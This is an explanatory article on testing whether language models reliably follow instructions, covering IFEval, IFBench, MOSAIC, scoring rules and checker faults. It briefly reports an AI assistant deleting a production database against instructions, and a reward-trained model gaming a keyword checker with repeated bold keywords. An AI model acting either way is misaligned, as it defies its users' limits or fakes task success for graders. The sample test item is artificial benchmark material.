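# Instruction-following reliability in language models, and how testing it differs from testing breadth of capability

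## What instruction-following reliability is and how it differs from breadth

Instruction-following reliability is how dependably a language model meets every stated requirement when users repeat a prompt, reword it, include several requirements in it or extend it over a long task. Researchers measure it separately from breadth, the range of subjects and tasks a model can handle, because a model may do well on one and poorly on the other.

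Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval (short for Instruction-Following Eval), a test of 541 prompts, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. In one prompt, a user requests a blog post of at least 400 words on the best way to get a good night's sleep. Writing the post is the task, and "at least 400 words" is a constraint, which is a requirement on the response that a tester can mark as met or not met. A post of 396 words does not meet the constraint, however good its advice. A program that decides whether a response meets a constraint is called a checker, and a few lines of code are enough to check this one by counting words.

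Suppose the user also wants a tone that would calm an anxious reader. A program can't check this by counting, so the tester has a second language model, called a judge, decide whether the response meets the requirement. For a prompt with several such requirements, the tester may write a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions specific to that prompt, such as "Does the post acknowledge that the reader is worried?" and "Does it offer something to try tonight?" People or a judge then grade the response against the rubric.

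The word count doesn't measure the quality of the post, so 400 words of nonsense about sleep would pass. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, concede this about IFEval and their own extension of it. They defend the choice by arguing that a response must satisfy the constraints to follow the whole prompt. That seems right, but it means that while a fail shows that the response did not do what the user wanted, a pass shows only that it might have.

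When prompts have more than one constraint, a model's compliance can be scored in two ways. The constraint-level pass rate is the share of all constraints that the responses meet. The task-level pass rate is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint. Suppose the sleep post must also have a title in double angular brackets and contain no commas, both IFEval constraint types. Ten such prompts contain thirty constraints. If a model misses three constraints, its constraint-level pass rate is 90%. Its task-level pass rate is also 90% if all three misses are in one response, but 70% if they are in three different responses. A user who needs every constraint met cares about the task-level rate. In the first IFEval results, reported by Zhou and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 met 83.57% of the constraints but satisfied only 76.89% of the prompts in full. The figures for Google's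 PaLM 2 Small were 55.76% and 43.07%.

### Breadth evaluation

Breadth evaluation samples many subjects or task types and reports how much of that range a model can handle. The best-known historical example is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) presented in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It contains 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice papers for professional exams. Each subject has at least 100 test questions, and the headline score is an average across the whole test. The largest version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, scored 43.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. The test was designed partly to expose such blind spots.

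BIG-bench took the same idea further. According to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks, among them linguistics, biology, software development and movie recommendation. Anyone could submit a task, and *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes the collection as a "living benchmark" for that reason. When it appeared in 2022, the best models averaged below 20 on a scale where human experts would come close to 100. Both tests belong to an earlier period. By early 2025 the best accuracy on MMLU had passed 90%, as Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*

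To score GPT-3 on MMLU, the researchers ended each prompt with the word "Answer:", compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the most probable letter as its answer. This is a sensible way to measure knowledge, but it doesn't test whether the model follows the answer format, because the model could not reply with a paragraph, two letters or "probably B". Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025), who tested 256 models in *When Models Can't Follow*, describe MMLU as mainly a test of knowledge retrieval and consider BIG-bench so varied that a tester would struggle to isolate instruction-following failures in it.

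Within instruction-following tests, breadth can also mean the range of constraint types. IFEval has 25 types, including word counts, forbidden words, a required language, a closing phrase and output in JSON (a format that other programs can read). IFBench, a later test, added 58 new types to test whether models could follow constraints beyond those 25. A good result over many constraint types shows wide coverage, which is easy to mistake for reliability.

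A test with a wide range of tasks would include the sleep post along with a contract summary and a debugging job. A test with a wide range of constraint types might keep the post but replace the word count with a ban on commas, then with a required last sentence. A reliability test would repeat the user's original request and check whether the post comes to 400 words each time.

There is some evidence that a model can improve on knowledge without getting better at following instructions. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares methods for choosing a small, high-quality subset of the example requests and responses used to train a model. Training on the chosen subsets improved results on benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality, but not on IFEval, where the model trained on the full data still did better. This result covers only one kind of training decision, so it cannot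 settle how closely the two properties move together in general. Still, a developer who checked only the knowledge benchmarks would have missed the difference.

### Being able to do something and doing it each time

Testing reliability on the sleep post, now with its three constraints, involves four questions. The first two are whether the response meets all three constraints at once and whether it does so on every run. Models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can yield 430 words on one run and 380 on another. Some variation remains even when the randomness is set to zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists rounding in computer arithmetic and changing server load among the causes.

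The third question is whether the model still succeeds after a small change to the prompt, say when the user asks for "a blog-style article" or changes the length to around 450 words. These slightly altered prompts are called cousin prompts. The last question is whether the model keeps following an instruction over time. A user may state the no-commas rule once, at the start, and expect it to apply to everything that follows. This is a standing instruction, which must hold for the rest of a conversation or a piece of agent work, in which the model takes actions with tools as well as writing text. In agent work, breaking an instruction can do much more harm than a stray comma. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it.

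Repetition and rewording have counterparts in older engineering fields. Rabanser and colleagues drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to split reliability into consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning a limit on the harm a failure causes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses consistency and robustness in much the same way, and treats them as properties that average accuracy does not capture. Both works cover much more than prompts with word limits, so their distinctions apply to the sleep post but their numbers do not.

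A model can have an ability without exercising it reliably. On any given prompt, it has some probability of success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks into three groups by that probability: those where success is practically impossible, those the model solves with a probability above a chosen threshold, and those in between, where results vary a great deal. A model that reaches 400 words nine times in ten can write a post of that length, but over ten independent runs there is about a 65% chance that at least one post will be too short. Researchers therefore use two measures: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all of them do.

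The gap between the two is large in practice, at least for agents. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to solve it consistently. Smaller models frequently matched or beat larger ones on consistency, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more from run to run.

A model capable enough to succeed on every prompt in every run would also be perfectly reliable, but the evidence from agents is discouraging about whether ordinary progress brings models near that limit. Over 24 months of releases, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, Rabanser and colleagues found only small improvements in overall reliability. The gains were moderate on simulated customer service and almost absent on open-ended research tasks. The study used only two benchmarks, and Rabanser and colleagues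 acknowledge that their way of separating reliability from accuracy involves subjective choices. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that models will become reliable simply by becoming more capable.

Not every failure to follow an instruction is a failure of reliability. In October 2025, Young and colleagues gave 256 models twenty short prompts with checkable answers. The models passed 43.7% of the time overall, but the rate was 12.0% on prompts that required manipulating letters, such as reversing them, and 66.9% on prompts about complying with constraints. A model that can never reverse the letters of a word lacks the ability, while one that succeeds in nine runs out of ten has the ability but lacks reliability. If each prompt is run only once, a failure looks the same in both cases.

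### How the subject arose

Before IFEval, researchers mostly relied on human graders or other language models to decide whether a response had followed its instructions. Zhou and colleagues objected that human grading was slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and that model grading depended on the accuracy of the grading model. Some instructions also made grading difficult, since two careful people can disagree about whether a text has "a funny tone". Zhou and colleagues therefore restricted the test to instructions that a simple program could verify, and published the prompts and code. The test left out much of what users ask for, but any laboratory could run it and get results that did not depend on a grader's opinion.

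Later tests used a wider range of constraints and combined them in more complicated ways. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists FollowBench, ComplexBench and IFBench as examples. Meanwhile, scores on IFEval rose towards the maximum. In 2025, Dong and colleagues tested 46 models and counted a prompt as passed only if the response met every constraint in it. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest, at 95.9%, which leaves fewer than five points for improvement. The best open model, LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct, scored 92.1%. GPT-4 had scored 76.89% two years earlier. The rise is clear, although the comparison is not exact because Dong and colleagues first corrected flawed prompts in the set.

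Dong and colleagues surveyed 36 instruction-following benchmarks and found that most aim to cover a wide range of task types, domains and constraint categories, which is useful because an assistant has to serve many kinds of user. One benchmark covers 23 languages, and another puts up to 500 keyword requirements on a single business report. Very few address whether a model that handles one request will also handle similar ones. Two examine what happens when the order of the constraints changes. CoDI-Eval rewrites its instructions in many forms, but Dong and colleagues argue that it does this for finer coverage and does not relate a model's results on one version of a request to its results on another.

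### Why a near-perfect average leaves reliability open

GPT-5's score of 95.9% on 541 prompts means that it passed 519 and failed 22, answering each prompt once, in one wording. Very different models could get the same score. One might fail on the same 22 prompts every time, perhaps because they all contain a constraint it handles badly, and its users could learn to avoid that constraint. Another might fail on about one prompt in 25 at random, with a different 22 on the next run, so any request could fail. Rabanser and colleagues make this point about agents, and it applies equally to the sleep post.

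Even a perfect benchmark score would not prove that a model follows instructions reliably. Dong and colleagues imagine two models that both score 100%, though only one can handle slightly different versions of the same requests. The score does not show this difference. In actual tests, GPT-5's score dropped to 78.4% when it had to pass every prompt in groups of ten such variants.

Vendrow and colleagues describe a life cycle in which researchers create a hard benchmark, models reach around 90 or 95%, and researchers attribute the remaining errors to faulty questions and move on to a harder benchmark. Developers then have no reason to fix the last few percent. This cycle advances the "capabilities frontier", the most advanced tasks a model can perform at all, but leaves the "reliability frontier", the most advanced tasks it performs consistently without error, unmeasured.

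To find out why models missed those last few percent, they cleaned subsets of fifteen older benchmarks, removing ambiguous questions and correcting wrong answers. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the apparent model failures came from errors in the test. But real failures remained, and on most of the cleaned sets, no model scored 100%, even though the material included grade-school arithmetic. Faulty prompts are an even less likely explanation for GPT-5's failures on IFEval, because its 95.9% score comes from the corrected prompts. At that rate, an operator who sent a thousand such requests a day could expect about 41 responses that broke at least one constraint.

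The prompts have also been public since 2023. Dong et al. and Young et al. warn that models may have overfitted to published test items during training. If so, a high score partly reflects familiarity with those prompts, and a model could reach 400 words on the sleep post but be less reliable on a request that no benchmark contains.

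## Choosing the instructions and writing the test prompts

To write an instruction-following test, a tester has to choose the constraints, the tasks they apply to, and a way to produce the prompts. These choices determine how much a failure reveals. If a model is asked for at least 400 words about sleep and writes 380, the problem is probably that it did not follow the instruction. If the task were to prove a theorem in at least 400 words, the model might have fallen short because it could not prove the theorem.

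### Form or meaning

Some constraints concern the form of a response, such as its length, keywords or layout, and others concern its meaning, such as its tone, audience or scope. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by how a tester can check them. Fixed rules are enough to check whether a response meets a constraint on form, but whether it meets a constraint on meaning depends partly on the judge.

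A model's score can depend heavily on which judge grades it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, had three judges grade the same responses and found that the choice of judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. A program always gives the same verdict on the same response. This consistency matters a great deal in a reliability test, because if a model passes nine runs out of ten, the tester needs to know that the one failure came from the model and not from the judge.

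The main drawback of constraints of form is that many of them are things few users would want. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises IFEval for this, citing its limits on the number of words in capital letters. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), which introduced IFBench, concedes that its own constraints can seem contrived. Results on form also don't always match results on meaning. Of the 14 models that Xu and colleagues tested on both, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on form and Claude Opus 4.6 on meaning. A tester who cares about both therefore has to test both, probably with constraints of form for most of the repeated runs and a smaller set of narrow yes-or-no questions about meaning.

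### Composing, writing or collecting the prompts

A program can combine tasks and constraints into thousands of prompts, control how often each constraint occurs, and produce new prompts when the old ones become familiar. It can also produce nonsensical prompts, such as Zhou and colleagues' example of one that requires five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. Human writers notice such contradictions and write more natural requests, but they are slow and expensive. Requests from real users show what people want from a model, but they seldom include clean, checkable constraints, so the tester usually has to add some. Most well-known tests mix these methods.

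For IFEval, Zhou and colleagues took simple requests and attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to each. One of the resulting prompts begins "Are hamburgers sandwiches? Please respond using only the Kannada language". They used a language model to find illogical combinations, which they removed. They then had it rephrase the remaining prompts so that a model could not succeed just by recognising one fixed wording. They checked and edited every prompt by hand, but some faulty ones remained, such as "Write a short riddle about [thai word]", which has an unfilled placeholder.

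Pyatkin and colleagues collected some of IFBench's 58 new constraint types from people who use language models and wrote others to cover skills such as counting and copying. They kept only those that a short program could check, such as "Maintain a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences". They attached most of the constraints to unpublished user requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had people confirm that each constraint suited its request, since a rule about code makes no sense in a summary. Some items are complete tasks on their own, such as "Count from 10 to 50 but only print multiples of 7." The test has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each.

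COLLIE takes a more formal approach. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COLLIE*, observed that many constraints on text either count something or fix its position, at the level of the character, word, sentence, paragraph or whole passage. They wrote a small grammar for combining such constraints. One item is "Generate a paragraph with exactly 4 sentences, each with between 10 and 15 words." In the grammar, where ξ stands for the response and ∧ means "and", this becomes:

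count(ξ, sentence, paragraph) = 4 ∧ count(ξ, word, sentence) ≥ 10 ∧ count(ξ, word, sentence) ≤ 15

The program uses this expression both to generate the English instruction and to check the response. This should keep the instruction and the check consistent, but one entry in the paper's list pairs "each word less than six characters" with a formula that allows six. That may be only a misprint, but if a test used that formula, a response with a six-letter word would break the instruction and still pass.

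Yao and colleagues also had to avoid impossible requests, such as a two-word sentence that begins with "The", and implausible ones, such as a sentence of 1,928 words. They therefore took the numbers and words from real text in Wikipedia, news articles and Project Gutenberg books. If a sentence in one of these sources has 82 characters, a request for an 82-character sentence has at least one natural answer. This produced 2,080 test cases built on 13 structures. In 2023, GPT-4 passed 50.9% of them. It always began a sentence with a required word when asked to, but ended one with a required word only 40 to 60% of the time.

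*FollowBench* (2023) starts with an instruction and adds one constraint at each level, up to five, to find where a model begins to fail. Its constraints cover content, situation, style, format and examples. For the sleep post, the first level might set only a word count, and the second might add a title. The order matters, because a drop at the fourth level could mean that four constraints are too many or that the newest one is unusually hard.

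InFoBench works in the opposite direction, breaking a complex request into a list of simple requirements. Its 500 prompts have an average of 4.5 yes-or-no questions each. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark as having an easy set and a hard set, which together cover 72 domains. The questions show which part of a request the model missed, but they are specific to each prompt, so a tester can't easily compare how a model handles the same constraint in different tasks.

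*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,645 prompts written by experts. The expert who wrote each prompt also wrote its rubric of up to 20 criteria, so that the rubric reflects what the writer meant. Of the prompts, 402 are single requests with at least six instructions, 736 are conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and 507 concern instructions in a system prompt, the text in which a developer sets a model's general behaviour. The writers kept a prompt only if a model failed to follow it. This makes the test harder, but the scores therefore do not estimate how often models fail on ordinary requests. GPT-5 averaged 77.9%, and its failure rate in everyday use could be much lower than 22.1%.

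### Separating compliance from task difficulty

The simplest way to separate compliance from task difficulty is to pair an easy task with an exact requirement. Nearly every current model can write about sleep, so a model that writes too little when asked for "at least 400 words" on the topic probably had trouble with the length requirement. Some IFBench items separate the two less well, such as a request for the European capitals north of 45 degrees, sorted by latitude. A model that sorts them wrongly may have misread the instruction, or it may not know where Ljubljana is. For similar reasons, He and colleagues told their writers to avoid prompts that overlapped with tests of factual knowledge.

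Existing requests often contain their own output requirements, which could clash with the ones under test. Xu and colleagues therefore had a language model reduce each request to the underlying task before adding new constraints. They also discarded tasks that a strong model could not solve in eight attempts.

Even an easy task can become hard once a constraint is added. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur twice. A model can write a good recipe or obey the constraint, but it will struggle to do both, so its score depends on which it prioritises. Pyatkin and colleagues checked their own prompts by hand to remove those whose task and constraint were incompatible.

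The tester can measure this trade-off by judging the answer as if the constraint were not there. Pyatkin and colleagues did this with a model they had trained by rewarding it for meeting constraints. They had GPT-4.1 rate how well each response answered the prompt with its constraints removed. After this training, the model met more constraints but received lower ratings. In one example, the task was to find the most profitable discount for a flower shop, in at least 972 words that included "shoulder", "physical" and other unrelated keywords. The response consisted of the keywords in bold, repeated over and over, which would have passed a checker that looked only for keywords and bold text.

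Running the task without the constraint also helps. If the model fails the plain task, failing the constrained version is weak evidence that it ignored the constraint. A pass is also weak evidence of compliance if the model's ordinary responses already meet the constraint, because it would have passed without the instruction.

### MOSAIC

Purpura and colleagues, at the bank Capital One, built MOSAIC to study constraints independently of the task. A program combines one of four easy writing tasks, such as a marketing email or an internal memo, with one of eight products and a list of 1 to 20 constraints. It draws the constraints from a pool of 21, which covers formatting, wording, sentence structure, meaning and business requirements, and shuffles their order. The program generated 765,472 prompts, and the researchers took a balanced sample of 4,000, with an average of 10.5 constraints each.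 They ran the models in November 2025. The abstract mentions five models, but the results cover seven.

Compliance varied greatly with the type of constraint:

| Constraint | Lowest compliance | Highest compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Keep sentences to 25 words or fewer | 99.6% (DeepSeek-R1 8B) | 99.95% (Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Respond in JSON | 97.2% (DeepSeek-R1 8B) | 100% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
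| Avoid given keywords | 74.8% (Mixtral 8x7B) | 99.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Avoid unsupported superlatives | 66.0% (DeepSeek-R1 8B) | 78.6% (Qwen3 8B) |
| Reach a set level of readability | 41.7% (DeepSeek-R1 8B) | 80.5% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Put the body in dashed lists | 7.0% (DeepSeek-R1 8B) | 98.6% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

The dashed lists are the most useful case for a tester. DeepSeek-R1 8B almost never produced them but did well on most of the other formatting constraints. Its score across all the formatting constraints was 77.2%, which could be mistaken for a moderate weakness across the whole category. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much larger model, produced the lists only 66.3% of the time.

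The high figures need more caution because the scoring was lenient. Most checkers gave a partial score between 0 and 1, and 0.5 or more counted as a pass, so a response could pass the sentence-length constraint with half its sentences too long. For constraints on meaning, the judge gave a mark out of ten, and a 5, defined as neutral, was enough to pass. All seven models scored above 99% on avoiding contradictions, but short marketing emails seldom contain any.

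Purpura and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B did best with up to about six constraints. With 7 to 15, results fluctuated for all the models, and above 15 nearly all of them got worse, particularly the two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The researchers measured the average share of constraints met in each response, so their results do not show how many responses met every constraint.

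Part of the decline may come from conflicts between constraints. A list of 20 of the 21 constraints includes almost every pair, and some pairs are hard to satisfy together. One constraint requires a special marker at the start of the response and another requires valid JSON, so a response can meet both only if the marker is inside the JSON. When Qwen3 8B satisfied one of these, it tended to miss the other (correlation −0.53). Required keywords also made it harder for most models to reach the readability target.

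The findings on position are less certain. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the start of the list more often, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better on later ones. For Claude and Gemini, compliance jumped at position 19 and fell sharply at position 20. However, only about 200 of the 4,000 prompts have a twentieth constraint, while all of them have a first. If models do worse on long lists in general, late positions will look worse even if position has no effect.

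*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing positions only among lists of the same length. The lists had 2 to 12 constraints in random order. Position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in whether a model met a constraint, and the small effects varied in direction with list length. Because this result averages across models, opposite tendencies in different models could still have cancelled out, and the lists were shorter than MOSAIC's longest. Shuffling the constraints takes almost no effort, so a tester may as well do it whether or not position matters.

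### Leakage and overfitting

Leakage happens when test prompts, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. A model can also overfit without leakage. If a developer trains it on thousands of new prompts that use IFEval's 25 constraint types, it may get better at those types without getting much better at following other instructions. According to Pyatkin and colleagues, the technical report for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B describes training data made this way.

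Their evidence for overfitting is the gap between the two tests. Tülu 3 8B, an open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. In mid-2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored below 50% on IFBench. This comparison exaggerates the problem, since Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench. A separate experiment is cleaner because it changed only the numbers in the constraints. The researchers trained one model on limits of, for example, 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. It did consistently worse than a model trained on the same range as the test. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did about as well as those trained on the test range, and often better.

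Models do learn something more general from such training. *VerIF* (2025) reports that training on five broad types of constraint, including length, keywords and style, also improved results on most of the IFEval types outside the training set. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 further constraint types for training, separate from the 58 in IFBench. After training on these and IFEval's types, a version of Tülu 3 8B rose from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The same model scored 92.2% on IFEval, so testing it only on familiar types would have greatly overstated how reliably it follows unfamiliar ones.

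Withholding some constraint types from training gives a better estimate of how a model will handle a new instruction. Withholding some values also helps, so the sleep post prompt might set a minimum of 430 words if 400 is common in public prompts. Neither works for long once the test is public. IFBench's types have been available since July 2025, and a developer can now train on them as easily as on IFEval's. Generating new prompts, as MOSAIC does, prevents a model from memorising the exact wording, but developers can still train it on the constraint types.

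Another approach is to keep the prompts secret. Scale AI's *Instruction Following* page describes a private set of 1,054 prompts, built because IFEval was limited to what a program could check and was prone to overfitting. More than 40 people wrote over 2,500 prompts without using language models or public sources, and several rounds of review removed more than half. The prompts covered creative writing, brainstorming, role play and similar tasks. Human graders answered 12 yes-or-no questions about each response and compared it with another model's response to the same prompt. Three people independently did each grading task.

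This protected the prompts and allowed constraints of meaning, but outsiders could not inspect the set, and the grading required a lot of paid work. Scale AI deprecated the test in January 2025. In the final table, scores for the 19 models ranged from 79.37 to 91.96, with OpenAI's o1 at the top, so little room was left to distinguish strong models. The page gives no reason for the deprecation and names no successor. Newer tests do parts of the same job. AdvancedIF has human-written prompts and rubrics, but it is public and uses a model as the judge. ComplexIF can generate new tasks as the old ones become familiar, but language models write the conversations.

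### A complete test item

The item below extends the sleep post to five constraints, three of form and two of meaning. It replaces "a calming tone", which would leave too much to the judge, with explicit requests for two things a worried reader would want. The prompt also says that the title doesn't count towards the 400 words. Otherwise, a post with 396 words and a six-word title could pass or fail depending on a counting rule that the prompt didn't state.

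```json
{
  "id": "sleep-post-01",
  "visibility": "private",
  "control_prompt": "Write a blog post on how to sleep well.",
  "prompt": "Write a blog post on how to sleep well. Put a title in double angular brackets on the first line. The post must have at least 400 words, not counting the title. Do not use commas anywhere. The reader is worried about sleeping badly: acknowledge the worry and suggest something to try tonight.",
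  "shuffle_constraints": true,
  "constraints": [
    {"id": "title", "type": "form", "scope": "first_line",
     "pattern": "^<<[^<>]+>>$", "decided_by": "checker"},
    {"id": "length", "type": "form", "scope": "after_first_line",
     "count": "words", "relation": ">=", "value": 400,
     "held_out_values": [430, 470], "decided_by": "checker"},
    {"id": "no_commas", "type": "form", "scope": "whole_response",
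     "count": ",", "relation": "==", "value": 0,
     "decided_by": "checker"},
    {"id": "worry", "type": "meaning", "scope": "whole_response",
     "question": "Does the post acknowledge that the reader is worried?",
     "decided_by": "judge"},
    {"id": "tonight", "type": "meaning", "scope": "whole_response",
     "question": "Does the post suggest something to try tonight?",
     "decided_by": "judge"}
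  ],
  "task_pass": "all_constraints"
}
```

The tester runs the control prompt first. If the model's posts are usually 700 words, it will hardly ever miss a minimum of 400, so a range of 400 to 430 words would be a better test of whether it follows the instruction.

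## Checking whether a response complies

A checker takes a response and returns a verdict on each constraint. For the three constraints of form in the sleep post, a few lines of Python are enough:

```python
import re

def check(response):
    first_line, _, rest = response.strip().partition("\n")
    return {
        "title": bool(re.fullmatch(r"<<[^<>]+>>", first_line.strip())),
        "length": len(rest.split()) >= 400,
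        "no_commas": "," not in response,
    }
```

The program separates the first line from the rest of the response. It then checks that the first line is a title in double angular brackets, that the rest has at least 400 words, and that there are no commas anywhere. If all three are true, the response has met the constraints on form, and a judge answers the two remaining questions about meaning.

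Even the word count depends on a rule the prompt doesn't specify. This program splits the text at spaces, so "don't" is one word, and so is a dash with a space on either side. A program that counted unbroken runs of letters would count "don't" as two words and ignore the dash. The choice wouldn't change the result for a post of 600 words, but a post of about 400 could pass under one rule and fail under the other.

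### Strict and loose scoring

Suppose a model begins with "Sure, here is your post:" and puts the title on the second line. The program finds no title on the first line and a comma in the greeting, so the response breaks two constraints even if the post alone would satisfy both.

To deal with such cases, Zhou and colleagues scored every IFEval response in two ways. Strict scoring checks the response as the model wrote it, while loose scoring also checks edited copies. The edits are deleting the asterisks that mark bold and italic text, deleting the first line in case it is a greeting, and deleting the last line in case it is a sign-off such as "Hope it helps." Combining these edits in every way, including no edit, produces eight versions of the response. Under loose scoring, a constraint counts as met if any of the eight meets it.

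Loose scoring can pass a post despite its greeting, but it can also pass one that is too short. Say the post has a three-word title and 398 words of text. In the original version, the greeting takes up the first line, so the title counts towards the length and brings it to 401 words. Removing the greeting puts the title in the right place and leaves no commas, but the text then has only 398 words. The response passes because each constraint is met in at least one version, even though no single version meets all three.

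The choice of scoring affects some models much more than others. Xu and colleagues ran seven open models on IFBench and reported both strict and loose scores. Loose scoring raised the share of prompts passed from 37.0% to 43.0% for Gemma 4 12B, but only from 44.0% to 44.7% for Qwen3.5 27B, which narrowed the gap between them from 7.0 points to 1.7. With only 300 prompts, each score has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, so neither gap is precise. Still, a tester who compared one model's loose score with another's strict score could easily rank them wrongly.

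Strict scoring is better when another program will read the output, because a greeting before a block of JSON can make that program fail. If a person will read the response, a greeting does little harm. A tester can record both scores and report the difference separately, since a model that adds a greeting on only some runs is unreliable in a way that loose scoring hides.

The tester also has to decide how to score empty or cut-off responses. Xu and colleagues counted them all as failures. Of 17,430 responses to the tasks that a program checked, 249 were empty, and 246 of those came from commercial models, partly because some providers' filters blocked certain prompts. Counting these as failures is reasonable, since a user who receives nothing hasn't got what they asked for, but a tester who wants to know why a model fails should list them separately.

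### Faults in IFEval

A checker can be wrong even when its code runs without errors. Dong and colleagues reviewed IFEval by hand, drew on reports from other users, and sorted the faults they found into four classes.

Some faults were in the code. One prompt required the "#" character to appear at least four times, but the code could count only the letters a to z, so it could not evaluate the response. Dong and colleagues changed it to accept any character. In other cases, the code ran but applied a different rule from the one in the prompt. One prompt asked for at least five sections while the code required exactly five, so a response with six sections would fail despite following the instruction.

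Other faults were in the settings, the values that the tester passes to the code for each prompt. One prompt required the letter "o" to appear at least six times, but its settings specified fewer than six, so the code failed responses that followed the instruction and passed those that broke it. Dong and colleagues found five prompts whose wording contradicted their settings, and rewrote the prompts to match the settings.

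A third class consisted of misleading typos. One prompt asked for two travel plans separated by exactly six asterisks, but the example it gave had seven. The check required six, so a model that copied the example would fail.

The last class contained conflicting demands that no response could meet in full. One prompt required the model to repeat the request word for word and to avoid commas, but the request contained commas. Dong and colleagues list six such prompts and removed the contradictory requirement from each. Without these corrections, even a perfect model could have scored at most 98.9% on the 541 prompts.

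The list of revised prompts has 49 entries, about 9% of the test. For 29 of them, the only problem was that the prompt required all capitals or all lower case without specifying English, while the code required English. Most models probably answered in English anyway, so the 9% figure overstates the damage. The reversed settings and impossible demands are fewer but more serious, because they produce the wrong verdict for nearly every model on every run.

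### Testing the checker

Dong and colleagues also automated the search for such faults. They gave GPT-5-mini the prompt, its settings and the checker's code, and had it look for mismatches. To test this method, they had a language model insert errors into prompts. GPT-5-mini detected 898 of 900 faulty cases while they were refining its instructions, and 2,997 of 3,000 in a later test. Deliberate errors may be easier to detect than accidental ones, but many of the original IFEval prompts it flagged were indeed flawed or ambiguous. The method is therefore a cheap first check before a person reads the prompts.

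Later work on IFBench found more problems of the same kind. When Xu and colleagues reused its constraints, they dropped one about nested bullet points, partly because its checker rejected any response with an asterisk outside a bullet marker, so a response that met the constraint could fail for having a word in bold. They also had saved responses showing that tasks were solvable, but for three tasks these no longer passed after they updated their checkers to the latest IFBench code. They kept the three tasks and counted them as failures for every model. Three tasks out of 1,245 hardly affect an average, but they show that updating a checker can change whether the same response passes.

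Audits of coding benchmarks have found much higher rates of error. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes audits of SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software. When 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were drawn from those that passed the screening, but a later audit found that the tests for 26 of them accepted wrong solutions. It is harder to test a software fix than to count commas, so these rates do not apply to IFEval, but the later audit shows that expert review can miss faults.

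Zhang and colleagues accepted a benchmark's verdicts in their study only after the benchmark had passed a set of checks, most of which would work for the sleep post. The tester starts with a post that meets every constraint and confirms that the checker accepts it. The tester then makes copies with one fault each: one with 399 words, one with a comma in the title, and one with no brackets. The checker should reject all of them. Next, the tester removes one rule at a time from the checker and reruns the posts. If removing the comma rule changes no verdict, no post in the set tests that rule. Finally, the tester repeats the checks to confirm that the verdicts are stable and reads any response whose verdict was unexpected.

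When almost every model fails a constraint, the tester needs to find out whether the constraint is very hard or the checker is broken. One IFBench constraint asks for a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, 12 of the 14 models failed it in all 369 of their attempts. But Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 4 of 31 attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2 of 31, so a response can pass. If no model had passed, the tester could have written such a story and run the checker on it to see whether the checker worked.

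### Why small errors matter more in a reliability test

Suppose a model always complies but the checker wrongly rejects 1% of correct responses. The model's average score is 99%, close to the true 100%. But suppose the tester runs each prompt ten times and counts it as passed only if all ten responses pass. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so a model that always complies appears to fail almost one prompt in ten.

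Checking several constraints makes this worse. If the checks on title, length and commas each have an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct post, ten correct posts must pass thirty checks, and the chance that all ten posts pass falls to 74%.

A checker can also hide failures. If a model complies on 90% of runs and the checker accepts one in five of the bad responses, the model will appear to comply on 92% of runs. That error looks small, but the model's chance of complying ten times in a row would be estimated at 43% when it is actually 35%.

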